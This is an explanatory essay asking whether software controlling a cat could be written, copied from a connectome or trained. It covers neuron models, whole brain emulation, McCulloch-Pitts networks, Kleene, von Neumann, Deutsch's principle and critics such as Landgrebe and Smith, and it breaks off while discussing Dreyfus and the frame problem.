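# Could the software that controls a cat be written, and what would that show about human-level software?

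## What it means to write an animal's software

A control program for an animal is software that takes in the animal's sensory input and produces the movements and learning the animal would produce. Nobody has such a program for a cat. According to an old argument about machine intelligence, one must still exist, because a cat's nervous system is a finite physical process and computers can reproduce physical processes. The argument then extends to human-level software, meaning a program that can do the range of intellectual work people do. If the human brain is a larger system of the same sort as a cat's, such software seems to be a larger program of the same sort. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, traces similar reasoning to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and thinks people have since drawn conclusions from it that it doesn't support.

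### A jump to a shelf

A cat on a kitchen floor looks up at a shelf, crouches and jumps, and its front paws land on the edge. In the second or two before take-off, its nervous system turns the shifting light reaching its two eyes into something like a height and a distance, then turns those into a timed sequence of muscle contractions. The cat cannot add force once it has left the ground, so its nervous system has to do most of this computation before then.

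Experiments on similar tasks give some idea of what that work involves. Mitchell (2025), in *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods to Let Me See*, describes a stand from which kittens jump down towards one of two striped panels and get food for choosing the vertical stripes. One kitten looked at both panels before jumping. The next day it had to rely on an eye that the experimenters had kept shut for about five weeks. It could no longer tell a closed trapdoor from an open one by sight, and felt for the surface with its front paws. The ability to jump down also depends on age. A four-week-old kitten scrambled down from a box 2.9 cm high but could not manage one of 5 cm, whereas kittens of two to three months jump from 72 cm or more. Kittens reared in the dark do even worse at first. In *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*,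 they initially found the closed door only with their whiskers or paws.

The better measurements of how animals judge a gap come from mice. In *Distance estimation from monocular cues in an ethological visuomotor task* (2022), Parker, Abe and colleagues had mice jump to platforms of three widths at distances of up to 22 cm. The mice jumped further when the gap was wider, so they were not relying on one or two fixed jumps, and they did not jump at all in the dark. With one eyelid stitched shut, they succeeded just as often, but they took about 5.6 seconds to decide instead of 2.5 and moved their heads more, which fits a switch to judging depth from how the view shifts as the head moves. When the researchers suppressed the part of the visual cortex that handles the view straight ahead, mice with both eyes open failed more often.

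A program that replaced the cat's nervous system would therefore continuously receive the light on both retinas, head motion signals from the inner ear, limb position signals from muscles and joints, and touch from whiskers and paws. It would send commands to the muscles, including those that turn the head and eyes, so its output would affect its next input. It would also have to change with experience, since a cat that misjudges a shelf may jump differently the next time, and a kitten's behavior has to develop into an adult cat's. The same program would have to produce stalking, washing, fighting and everything else cats do.

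### Neurons, wiring and bodies

In the animal, neurons, or nerve cells, do most of this work. A typical neuron receives signals from many others and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron makes another more or less likely to spike. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of these changes.

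A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. Researchers make one by cutting a dead brain into very thin slices, photographing the slices under an electron microscope and tracing each cell from slice to slice. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, point out that the map omits how each neuron responds over time (its dynamics) and the chemical influences that alter those responses (its modulation).

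To get from a map to something that runs, modellers replace each neuron with a formula. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit with a single changing quantity, the voltage *u*:

τ · d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*_rest) + *R* · *I*(*t*)

Here *I* is the current arriving from other neurons, *R* is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how fast charge leaks away. Input pushes the voltage *u* up, and the leak pulls it towards its resting value. If *u* reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and *u* drops to a reset value. Inputs that arrive close together can therefore trigger a spike when the same inputs, spread out, would not, because the charge from each would leak away before the next arrived. In the simplest networks each synapse is a fixed number, the amount by which a spike in one neuron changes the voltage of the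 next. More detailed models let that number change with activity.

The formula takes only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each millisecond of activity, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. It leaves out, among other things, the shape of the cell's branches and its ability to fire in bursts. Modellers also need values for the resistances, thresholds and synaptic strengths, which are hard to obtain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons argues that even for small animals, getting the data to set these values is the central difficulty and a bigger problem than storing and computing them.

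A model nervous system also needs a body to control. An embodied model controls a simulated or real body and receives sensory feedback from its movements. Without a body, a modeller can check whether a signal for "shelf ahead" reaches the neurons that drive the legs, but not whether the animal would land on the shelf.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between simulating a system and emulating it. A simulation matches the system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of biological detail. A program that made a virtual cat land on a shelf by different means from a cat's brain would be a simulation, while one that worked as the brain does would be an emulation.

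Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

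The distinction goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. A footnote there makes it exact. Let the original system have a state *x* that changes by a rule *f*, under inputs *I*, and produces outputs through *g*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with its own rule *F* and output function *G*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

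Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for any brain. Networks of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until two runs look nothing alike. The roadmap therefore accepts a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, because the original brain might have behaved the same way. By this standard, a cat's control program has to produce jumps that the particular cat could have made, but need not reproduce a past jump to the millimetre.

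Definitions of "emulation" vary. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) treats an emulation as a simulation that copies mechanisms. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* reserves the term for models that include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish types of cell, use at least point neurons (such as integrate-and-fire neurons), and run on the timescale of spikes. A model can meet all these conditions and still predict the animal badly.

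A control program, as defined above, only has to get the behaviour right, so a simulation would be enough if it also got the behaviour right in situations nobody recorded. A program fitted to a thousand filmed jumps could fail on a wobbling shelf for much the same reason that the diary model produces a false memory. An emulation is more likely to handle the wobbling shelf if the modellers chose the right level of detail, but nobody yet knows which level that is.

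### Writing, copying and training

People could get a control program in three ways. They could write it, designing it from an understanding of how the job is done, as an engineer writes the software for a lift. They could copy it from measurements of a brain. Or they could train it, letting a learning procedure adjust a program, usually a very large set of numbers, until it behaves well enough.

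Fruit fly researchers have used all of them. Minnick and colleagues note that earlier controllers for a simulated fly body were either written by hand or trained by trial and reward, whereas theirs runs a measured connectome without training it. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) mixes methods by building the connectome into a controller's architecture. A learning procedure can then set what the connectome doesn't specify.

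Writing, copying and training a cat's software require different amounts of understanding. Someone writing it needs to know why the cat's visual system is organised as it is. According to the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, copying should require only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours. The behaviour would emerge when the copy ran, whether or not the experimenters could explain it. They would still need some understanding, if only to decide which measurements matter. Training requires less knowledge of the animal's insides, though somebody must supply the experience to learn from and a way of scoring the result. A copied or trained program might therefore run well even if its makers couldn't explain how a cat judges a jump onto a shelf. This matters for the second half of the argument, which is that the cat's software would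 teach us something about ourselves.

A control program is possible in principle if it exists, whether or not anyone has it, and could run on some computer. It is possible in practice if people, with their tools, can find it and run it. If physics is computable, simulating a cat's brain atom by atom is possible in principle, but it is far from possible in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues report that atomic simulations typically cover billionths of a second or less, and at best a few millionths. They judge that even a single neuron cannot be simulated at that level for any useful length of time.

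### The argument in four steps

The argument can now be set out.

1. A cat's control system is a physical process that a computer can reproduce.
2. So a program for it exists.
3. People and their tools could obtain that program.
4. A human differs from a cat in amount and not in kind, so the same holds for human-level software.

Step 1 relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything that a physical system can compute. According to the roadmap, step 1 would still hold if something in the brain were uncomputable, as long as it made no difference to behaviour. The brain does not have to be a computer either. Searle denies that it makes sense to call the brain a computer as a plain matter of fact, but he finds it obvious that a computer can simulate the brain's operations, as it can simulate the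 weather.

Step 2 follows from step 1 and claims only that such a program exists in principle. Step 3 claims that it can be written in practice, which the Church–Turing thesis doesn't support, as the roadmap acknowledges. Copying a brain requires further assumptions. The most interesting is scale separation, which means that at some level between atoms and whole brain regions, everything smaller can be ignored. Lasers have such a level, since physicists can predict a beam without following each atom, but turbulent fluids don't. Whether brains have one is an empirical question, and if they don't, there is no workable way to copy them.

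Step 4 is a claim about animals, and what it requires depends on whether the software is copied from a brain or written. For copying, it may be enough that human brains consist of the same sorts of parts as cat brains, only more of them. Writing requires much more, because the principles that explain how a cat leaps to a shelf would also have to explain how a person understands contract law. People who are confident about the human case tend to have copying in mind. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now regard emulating a human brain as "a matter of when, not if", probably a few decades off, with emulations of smaller animals as steps towards it.

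A cat is simple only compared with a human. Its brain is much bigger than a mouse's, and researchers have so far modelled only regions of the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The question is also about behaviour, so a program that made every jump the cat would make is a control program whether or not it feels anything. This holds even if Searle is right, as he may be, that running a program can never by itself amount to having a mind.

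Disagreements about the argument are mostly about a particular step. Those who think that no program could capture even a simple animal deny step 1 and consider the later steps irrelevant. Those who think an animal's program would reveal little about a human's can accept the first three steps but deny step 4. Others think that writing an animal's program would be most of the work of writing a human's, so they accept all four steps but expect nearly all the difficulty to be in step 3. Those who think that complexity is the only obstacle also accept all four steps, and they take the lack of a cat program as a sign of how much work remains.

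## The view that only complexity stands in the way

People who hold this view think that a cat's nervous system does nothing a machine couldn't do, and that nobody has the cat's program simply because it is so large. Their case begins with Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they treated neurons as switches and worked out what networks of switches can do. Other researchers were already studying networks of neurons mathematically. But according to Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, McCulloch and Pitts were the first to use logic and Turing's notion of computation to explain how a brain might produce thought.

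### Neurons as switches

The model neuron either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock that the whole network shares. It fires if enough of its excitatory synapses and none of its inhibitory ones were active at the previous tick. The wiring and the thresholds never change. McCulloch and Pitts knew that a real neuron's threshold shifts after it fires and that learning alters its synapses. They argued that a fixed network could still behave in the same way, though perhaps with different timing. To replace learning, the fixed network needs loops where activity can keep circulating as a trace of an earlier event. McCulloch and Pitts thought this substitution left the logic of the behaviour unchanged, but they did not think that brains actually learn this way.

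Suppose a neuron needs two active excitatory synapses to fire. If two other neurons have one synapse each on it, it fires only after both have fired, which is a logical AND. If they have two synapses each, either neuron is enough, which is an OR. If the first has two excitatory synapses and the second has an inhibitory one, the neuron fires when the first has fired and the second hasn't. If only one neuron connects to it, with two excitatory synapses, it repeats that neuron's signal one tick later. Networks that combine these four arrangements can carry out any logical rule about a fixed stretch of recent input, except one that requires firing when none of the inputs has fired during that stretch.

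McCulloch and Pitts's worked example is an illusion of the skin. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a sensation of heat, while longer contact produces only a sensation of cold. Let *H* be a heat receptor and *C* a cold receptor, and let *hot* and *cold* be two neurons that fire when the person has those sensations. The rules are:

*hot*(*t*) = *H*(*t*−1) OR [*C*(*t*−3) AND NOT *C*(*t*−2)]

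*cold*(*t*) = *C*(*t*−2) AND *C*(*t*−1)

Two extra neurons are enough to build this. Neuron *A* fires one tick after *C* does. Neuron *B* fires if, at the previous tick, *A* fired and *C* did not. The *cold* neuron fires if both *A* and *C* fired, and the *hot* neuron fires if *H* or *B* fired.

If the object touches the skin briefly, *C* fires at tick 0 only. *A* fires at tick 1, *B* at tick 2 (because *C* has stopped firing) and *hot* at tick 3. If *C* fires at ticks 0 and 1, then *A* and *C* both fire at tick 1, so *cold* fires at tick 2 and *B* does not fire.

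When the cold object leaves the skin, *A* fires once more after *C* has stopped, *B* responds, and *hot* fires, however long the contact lasted. The network follows its two rules, but the rules don't quite match the description in words, which was that longer contact feels only cold. Also requiring that *C* was silent at *t*−4 would fix the problem. Such errors are easy to find and repair in a network of six neurons, but finding them might be most of the work for a whole cat.

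### What a finite network can recognise

McCulloch and Pitts also tried to say what networks with loops can do, but the logician Stephen Kleene found that part of their paper obscure and came across an apparent counterexample. In August 1951 he worked the problem out afresh for the RAND Corporation. His paper *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* defines an event as any property of the history of inputs, such as "this input neuron has fired an odd number of times". It proves that a network can recognise an event if and only if the event is regular, which means that it can be built from patterns of fixed length with three operations: allowing either of two patterns, putting one pattern after another, and repeating a pattern any number of times.

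Kleene proved the same for every finite automaton, a machine that moves in steps between a fixed, finite number of internal states. On-off neurons are therefore as capable as any other digital parts, if the machine is finite. Kleene's example of an event that such machines cannot recognise is an input neuron firing at ticks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, and at no other time. The gaps between firings keep growing. Once a gap lasts more ticks than the machine has states, the machine must repeat a state. It then goes through the same cycle of states until the next firing, so it cannot detect whether that firing comes at the right tick.

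Piccinini points out that McCulloch and Pitts did not prove their networks equal to Turing machines. People often say they did, and McCulloch himself helped to spread the idea. According to Piccinini, they expected a network to need an external tape, as an unlimited memory, to match a Turing machine. This difference hardly matters for a cat, because cats don't have unlimited memories either.

Animals do not live for ever, and a network without loops can recognise any event over a fixed, finite time. Kleene called the question of reducing other mechanisms to such networks "trivial" for that reason, but he also saw the problem with relying on it. If a network treats each stretch of experience as one long pattern, then behaviour at the age of 60 that depends on something that happened at the age of 10 needs a chain of more than a trillion neurons just to delay the signal. A man who burns his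 hand on a stove on Monday needs one network to keep him away from it on Tuesday and a partly different one on Wednesday. With a loop, a single neuron that excites itself can hold the memory, because once it has fired it keeps firing.

### Von Neumann's argument and his reservations

The mathematician John von Neumann addressed this question in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948. People had often named human abilities that they claimed were too complicated for any mechanism. Von Neumann replied that a finite network can carry out anything that someone can describe completely and unambiguously. A critic who specifies exactly what a machine supposedly cannot do has therefore specified a network that does it. Only behaviour that nobody can fully describe would escape this argument, so it strongly supports the view that only complexity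 stands in the way.

He acknowledged that nervous systems also work through continuous quantities, such as the chemistry of the blood, and that he had treated them as purely digital to simplify the discussion. He also had two reservations about the conclusion.

The network might be too big. When the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch, von Neumann guessed that people could describe the outwardly visible functions of the nervous system in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and could then draw a network that performed them. He suspected that it would be much larger than a real brain, and possibly too large to fit in the universe. In that case, he thought, the exercise would have missed the real problem, which was finding a network that fits inside a skull, runs on the body's energy supply and can grow under the control of genes.

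His other reservation was that people might not be able to describe all of an animal's behaviour together, though he thought they could always describe any particular piece of it and that denying this would be a kind of mysticism. A triangle with straight sides is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their outlines or consist only of shading, and the list gets vaguer as it grows. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of recognising that one thing looks like another. Von Neumann saw no way of knowing whether a full account of that ability would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some wholly impractical number. Anyone trying to define what counts as a landing place for a cat would have the same trouble with shelves, branches, piano lids and half-open drawers.

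Von Neumann then suggested that the simplest description of what the visual part of the brain does may be a description of its connections. A statement of what a simple machine does is usually shorter than its wiring diagram. But for a very complicated machine, any attempt to put the behaviour into words may produce something longer and harder to handle than the machine itself. He hinted that results in logic pointed the same way, but he didn't prove this for brains. If he was right, people could have the cat's program without ever having a readable account of what cats do.

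Some of the obstacles he described have since gone. The largest computers of 1948 had about 20,000 switching elements, and he put the human nervous system at around 10^10 neurons. Single chips now contain more than 10^10 transistors, though a transistor does less than a neuron. He also described a limit he called intellectual. Engineers had no theory of very complicated machines, and he thought that without one they were unlikely to build anything much more complicated than the machines they already had. He even suspected that greater complexity might involve a difference of principle, not just of quantity. His position therefore supports the view about what is possible for a machine, but gives less support to anyone who says "only complexity" to mean that the rest is just more work.

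### The physical version

Von Neumann's argument starts from a description of behaviour, so it is only as good as that description. A later argument starts from physics and does not need one. It relies on Turing's discovery of a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine as its program. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can likewise perfectly simulate every physical system that could be realised with finite resources. By "perfectly" he meant that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the simulation from the system, even statistically. Stephen Wolfram published a similar claim in the same year, so the encyclopedia entry *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle* credits both.

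Taken literally, the principle is false for an ordinary computer in the world of classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than there are possible inputs to a Turing machine. Deutsch responded by defining a universal quantum computer and arguing that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. A quantum computer may be much faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer could eventually compute any function that a quantum computer can. A simulation of a cat would only need to keep its errors smaller than the noise in the cat's brain, so it wouldn't have to be perfect.

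The principle is a claim about nature, and logic alone cannot establish it. Deutsch compared it to the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute that law, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. He saw nothing paradoxical in a physical device that computes what no Turing machine can. Those who think that brains are not computable must hold that the brain, or something in it, is such a device. The known physics of neurons gives little support to that view, so step 1 of the argument looks fairly safe.

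The principle sets no limit on how long the simulation takes or how long the program is. *Quantized* gives a more practical version, in which the simulation may be approximate but must be efficient, and adds that nobody has deduced this version from the laws of physics. One reason is that physicists have no agreed theory of quantum gravity. That gap probably doesn't matter for simulating a cat's brain, where conditions are far less extreme than in a black hole. Efficiency does matter, because a program that took a billion years to compute one jump couldn't control a cat.

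### From the principle to a plan

The roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 and starts from the physical Church–Turing thesis. It is in effect a plan for acting on von Neumann's suggestion that the wiring may be the simplest description available. The plan is to measure the wiring, along with whatever else affects how the parts respond, and run the result.

Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the goal of such a plan as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". This is an advantage over writing a program, because whoever copies a visual system doesn't have to say what a triangle is.

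But someone copying a brain still has to decide what to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom compare the task to writing software that imitates an old computer. Such software usually needs to reproduce only the contents of the memory and the operations of the processor, and can ignore the electronics. If the old machine produced an analogue video effect, however, the software may need to simulate the circuits in detail. Engineers know which features of a computer matter because other engineers designed it that way, but nobody designed the cat. The plan therefore relies on scale separation. It also assumes that people can understand the components at the chosen level well enough to simulate them, and that a computer will exist that can run them all. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the physical principle is true.

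### A table that would control a cat

Little follows from the fact that a program for controlling a cat exists, because a crude one could be just a lookup table. If time is divided into steps and the cat receives *b* bits of input at each step, there are 2^(*bT*) possible input histories after *T* steps. The table lists each history with the muscle commands that the cat would give after it. To control the cat, a computer finds the row for the input history so far and sends out the commands in that row. The table also covers learning, because a cat that fell off a shelf earlier has a different history from one that didn't, and so a different row.

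With *b* = 1,000 and *T* = 10, the table has 2^10,000 entries, or about 10^3,010, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. These values of *b* and *T* are also far too low for a cat. A cat's optic nerves have many more than 1,000 fibres, and if each step lasts a hundredth of a second, ten steps cover a tenth of a second, much less than the time a cat spends crouching before a jump. Covering a full second at 1,000 bits per step would require about 10^30,103 entries.

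Such a table is finite, so it counts as a program in principle. Von Neumann complained that formal logic treats all finite numbers of steps alike, even those too large to complete within the lifetime of the universe. A proof that some program exists has the same weakness, because the table would suffice as the program, whether for a cat, a person or a random number generator.

A short program can replace some big tables, but not most. The self-exciting neuron, for example, replaces an enormous table of the form "has this input ever fired?" with one cell and a loop. But there are 2^*N* possible tables of *N* bits, and fewer than 2^(*N*−100) programs that are more than 100 bits shorter than that. So fewer than one table in 2^100 has a program that saves more than 100 bits. Almost every conceivable pattern of behaviour is therefore incompressible, and if a cat's were like that, no amount of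 effort would produce its software.

The best reason to think that a cat's behaviour is one of the rare exceptions is that a brain of about 30 grams produces it in real time. That brain contains something like 3 × 10^24 atoms. If a few hundred bits are enough to record each atom's type, position and motion, a description of the whole brain takes about 10^27 bits. Adding the laws of physics, which are short by comparison, gives a program vastly smaller than the table. The physical argument is strongest here because it claims that a program exists and also puts a rough ceiling on its length.

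A ceiling of 10^27 bits on the program's length is still much too high to be useful. Nobody could measure that many bits in a brain, and the program would run hopelessly slowly, since researchers cannot usefully simulate even one neuron atom by atom. A workable program has to be far shorter. One reason to hope that such a program exists is that a genome is enough to start a cat growing, although von Neumann thought that genes probably hold only general cues and not a full description of the animal. The physical principle alone does not guarantee a shorter program, because it would hold even if every atom in a cat's brain affected how the cat jumps.

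Someone can fully accept steps 1 and 2 and still doubt that anybody will ever have a cat's software. Step 3 depends on whether there is a compact program that people could obtain and store, and that could run fast enough to keep up with the animal. If the program is short because cats work by a few general principles, people may be able to write it, and may learn something that applies to humans. If the shortest workable version is more or less the wiring diagram, copying is the natural route, and having the cat's program would bring people closer to human-level software mainly by giving them practice at copying brains.

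## The view that no program could capture even a simple animal

Some philosophers and biologists think the argument fails at step 1 because nobody could write the software of a cat, a fly or even a worm. They think that living things, without having souls or breaking the laws of physics, do something that computers cannot reproduce, though they disagree about what it is. Some of the best-known critics, when they spell out their position, accept step 1 and object to step 3 instead.

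### Brains as complex systems

The broadest objection comes from Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that copes with the world at least as well as people do, is impossible. They think the same of a machine with the general abilities of a crow. Their premises are:

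1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system's behaviour requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that nobody can emulate humans, and so nobody can build an AGI. Their argument applies equally to cats and worms, because they count every organism as a complex system. By this they mean a system that takes in energy that keeps it away from equilibrium, behaves in ways that depend on its surroundings, and has a set of possible states that changes over time.

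Their 2026 paper bases premise 4 on the idea that such systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the average over a long stretch of one run equals the average over many runs. They borrow a non-ergodic example in which a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, the money grows by 5% a round, but a single gambler's typical growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average has grown about 130-fold, while the typical gambler has about half a percent of the original stake.

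Landgrebe and Smith think that this undermines machine learning. A learning procedure adjusts a program *f* to reduce its average error on *n* recorded examples:

*R̂* = (1/*n*) · Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the program's answer to *x*ᵢ is from the correct answer *y*ᵢ. A low *R̂* is good evidence of low future error only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Animals live in a changing world, so this condition fails. A program fitted to recordings of a cat in a flat would not be guaranteed to work in a barn.

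That is true, but a kitten reared in a flat has no such guarantee either, and it usually manages in a barn. Non-ergodicity also doesn't stop a computer from reproducing a process. Anyone can simulate the gamble with a coin toss and a multiplication. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems, but the important difference is that we know the gamble's rule and don't know the brain's. They more or less accept this. They claim that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations, parameters and starting conditions, not that the system would still be uncomputable if somebody knew its dynamics. For a human brain, the information needed would include the quantum state of about 10^26 particles.

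Someone who makes this objection accepts step 1 but rejects step 3. It is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but nobody proposes to do that. Anyone who copies a cat's brain at the level of neurons and synapses is assuming scale separation, and the number of particles matters only if that assumption is false.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system. But in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) notes that premise 4 could mean either that no mathematics known today can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim, and they compare it to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing showed that such a program would lead to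 a contradiction, but Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith derive none. They show that existing methods fail, and they cite eminent physicists who expected no breakthrough. He adds that their main textbook on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

Rapaport also rejects premise 2, arguing that there is no generic human brain to emulate, only particular people's brains, and that an AGI would only need to fall within the range of human ability. People act on incomplete models of the world and make mistakes. A self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety to be safer than a human driver. I find no answer to these objections in the 2026 restatement.

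### Predicting one cat and behaving like a cat

Premise 3 requires a model that predicts behaviour, which could mean forecasting what one particular cat will do or producing behaviour that a cat might produce. These are very different achievements. For example, no weather model can forecast whether it will rain in Oxford on a given afternoon a month ahead, but a model run for a month still produces fronts, storms and dry spells much like real ones.

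Weather forecasts fail because the atmosphere is chaotic. Suppose a small error *e* in the starting state doubles every *d* seconds. The forecast then stays within a tolerance *ε* for only about *d* · log₂(*ε*/*e*) seconds. If *d* is one second, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely gains about ten seconds. Rapaport quotes a passage in which Landgrebe and Smith conclude that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results deviate exponentially from reality. Such deviation rules out a long forecast of one cat's behaviour, but Sandberg and Bostrom's standard requires only behaviour that the cat could have shown.

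Landgrebe and Smith also object that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. This is a serious defect in a forecast, but a control program needs only one trajectory, since a real cat follows only one. They come close to this distinction between forecasting and control in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), where they accept that a machine can partially emulate a mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. Experiments would then have to determine how much of a cat such an emulation could include.

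The comparison with weather makes the cat program look easier than it is in one way, because meteorologists know the equations for moving air, whereas nobody has the equivalent for a cat's brain at a usable level of detail. A poor model might drift into behaviour that no cat shows, such as endless circling. The program also has to perform tasks, such as landing on a shelf, which a weather model does not. But a cat lining up a jump keeps looking at the shelf, so new sensory input can correct errors that would otherwise grow, much as forecasters correct a model with new observations.

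The claim about crows gives the clearest test of Landgrebe and Smith's view. It would be false if a program controlled a body that foraged, avoided predators and solved unfamiliar problems about as well as a crow, for months, in places that were not used to build or train the program. They propose a similar test for AI, using constantly renewed material that is absent from the training data, and they expect machines to fail. A program that passed an easier version of the test for a worm would count against premise 4, although they could reply that it captured only part of the worm. A program's failure to predict a particular crow's next move would not support their view, because nobody can reliably predict that for a real crow.

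### Uses that nobody listed

The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman deny step 1 more directly. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), they conclude that no Turing machine can compute everything that organisms do. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an animal with goals. A screwdriver, for example, can turn screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. They argue that nobody can deduce one of these uses from another or list them all in advance.

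Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm starts from a fixed stock of objects, properties and rules, and can only recombine them. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving about at random, it might discover that the block is hard and has sharp corners. But it would have no way of knowing that this discovery brings it closer to its goal and that pushing the block to the left does not. If its programmers had told it that hard corners break coconuts, it wouldn't have discovered anything. Crows and chimpanzees do make such discoveries, and Roli and colleagues think that even bacteria must be able to, in a much more limited way. In a later paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Djedovic and colleagues likewise hold that all organisms, from bacteria to humans, can pick out what is relevant.

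A cat that meets a laptop for the first time may find that it makes a warm bed. A program could do the same without a list of uses for laptops that includes "bed". It would have to register warmth, seek it when the body is cold, and remember where it was. The possible uses of a laptop may be impossible to list, but a cat's nerves carry a limited amount of information each second, and its muscles can respond in a limited number of distinguishable ways. Every use the cat makes of the laptop is some pattern of these signals. McCulloch, Pitts and Kleene showed that a finite network can carry out any rule that links input histories of limited length to outputs. Even if a laptop's uses cannot all be listed, therefore, they are not an example of behaviour that no program could produce.

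Roli and colleagues would answer that a program has no reason to pick one pattern over another, because nothing matters to it. In their account, an organism has goals because its parts constantly rebuild one another, and it dies if they stop. They add that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does originates from within. This overlooks memory, which even McCulloch and Pitts's self-exciting neuron has, since its response to a present input depends on what happened earlier. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, makes the same point about language models, whose weights store the effects of their training.

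Their best evidence comes from artificial life. In a simulation called Avida, digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete, and some evolve into parasites. Roli and colleagues report that such simulations always eventually stop producing new kinds of complexity, and they blame the lack of real agency. But the simulated worlds are also far simpler than a pond, which might explain the result equally well.

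They make two concessions that matter for a cat. The first is that algorithms may be able to model most of what a living system does, and that modellers can always extend a model to include a behaviour it missed. They deny only that this process would ever be complete. The second is that experiments may be unable to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing. Jaeger (2023) similarly calls true AGI "extremely unlikely" within current methods, but sets aside "mere mimicry", which would be enough for a control program.

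*Closing the Loop* (2024) offers another reply. It agrees with much of Jaeger's account, but objects that he and his colleagues consider only Turing machines and conventional computers. If an animal needed an unconventional kind of computing, people might still build something that behaved like a cat, but step 1 would fail for ordinary software.

When a program does something surprising, Roli and colleagues hold that the behaviour was implicit in its rules all along. That could be said of any success, so it is hard to say what would change their minds. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, complain that biologists often invoke agency in ways that no experiment could refute, and propose measurable signs of it, such as whether a system changes what its surroundings allow it to do. A fair test would give crows and a program the same unfamiliar objects, fix the scoring beforehand,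 and keep the objects secret from the programmers. If the program did as well as the crows, Roli and colleagues could still deny that it was an agent, but their claim about behaviour would be harder to defend.

### Relevance and the rabbit's nose

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had pressed a related objection since the 1960s. AI researchers then hoped to give a program common sense by storing millions of facts. Dreyfus thought the hard part was knowing which facts mattered at a given moment. When something in the world changes, a program has to work out which of its stored facts still hold, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested grouping facts into descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party. But the program would then need to recognise which situation it was in, which would require further descriptions, and so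 on without end.

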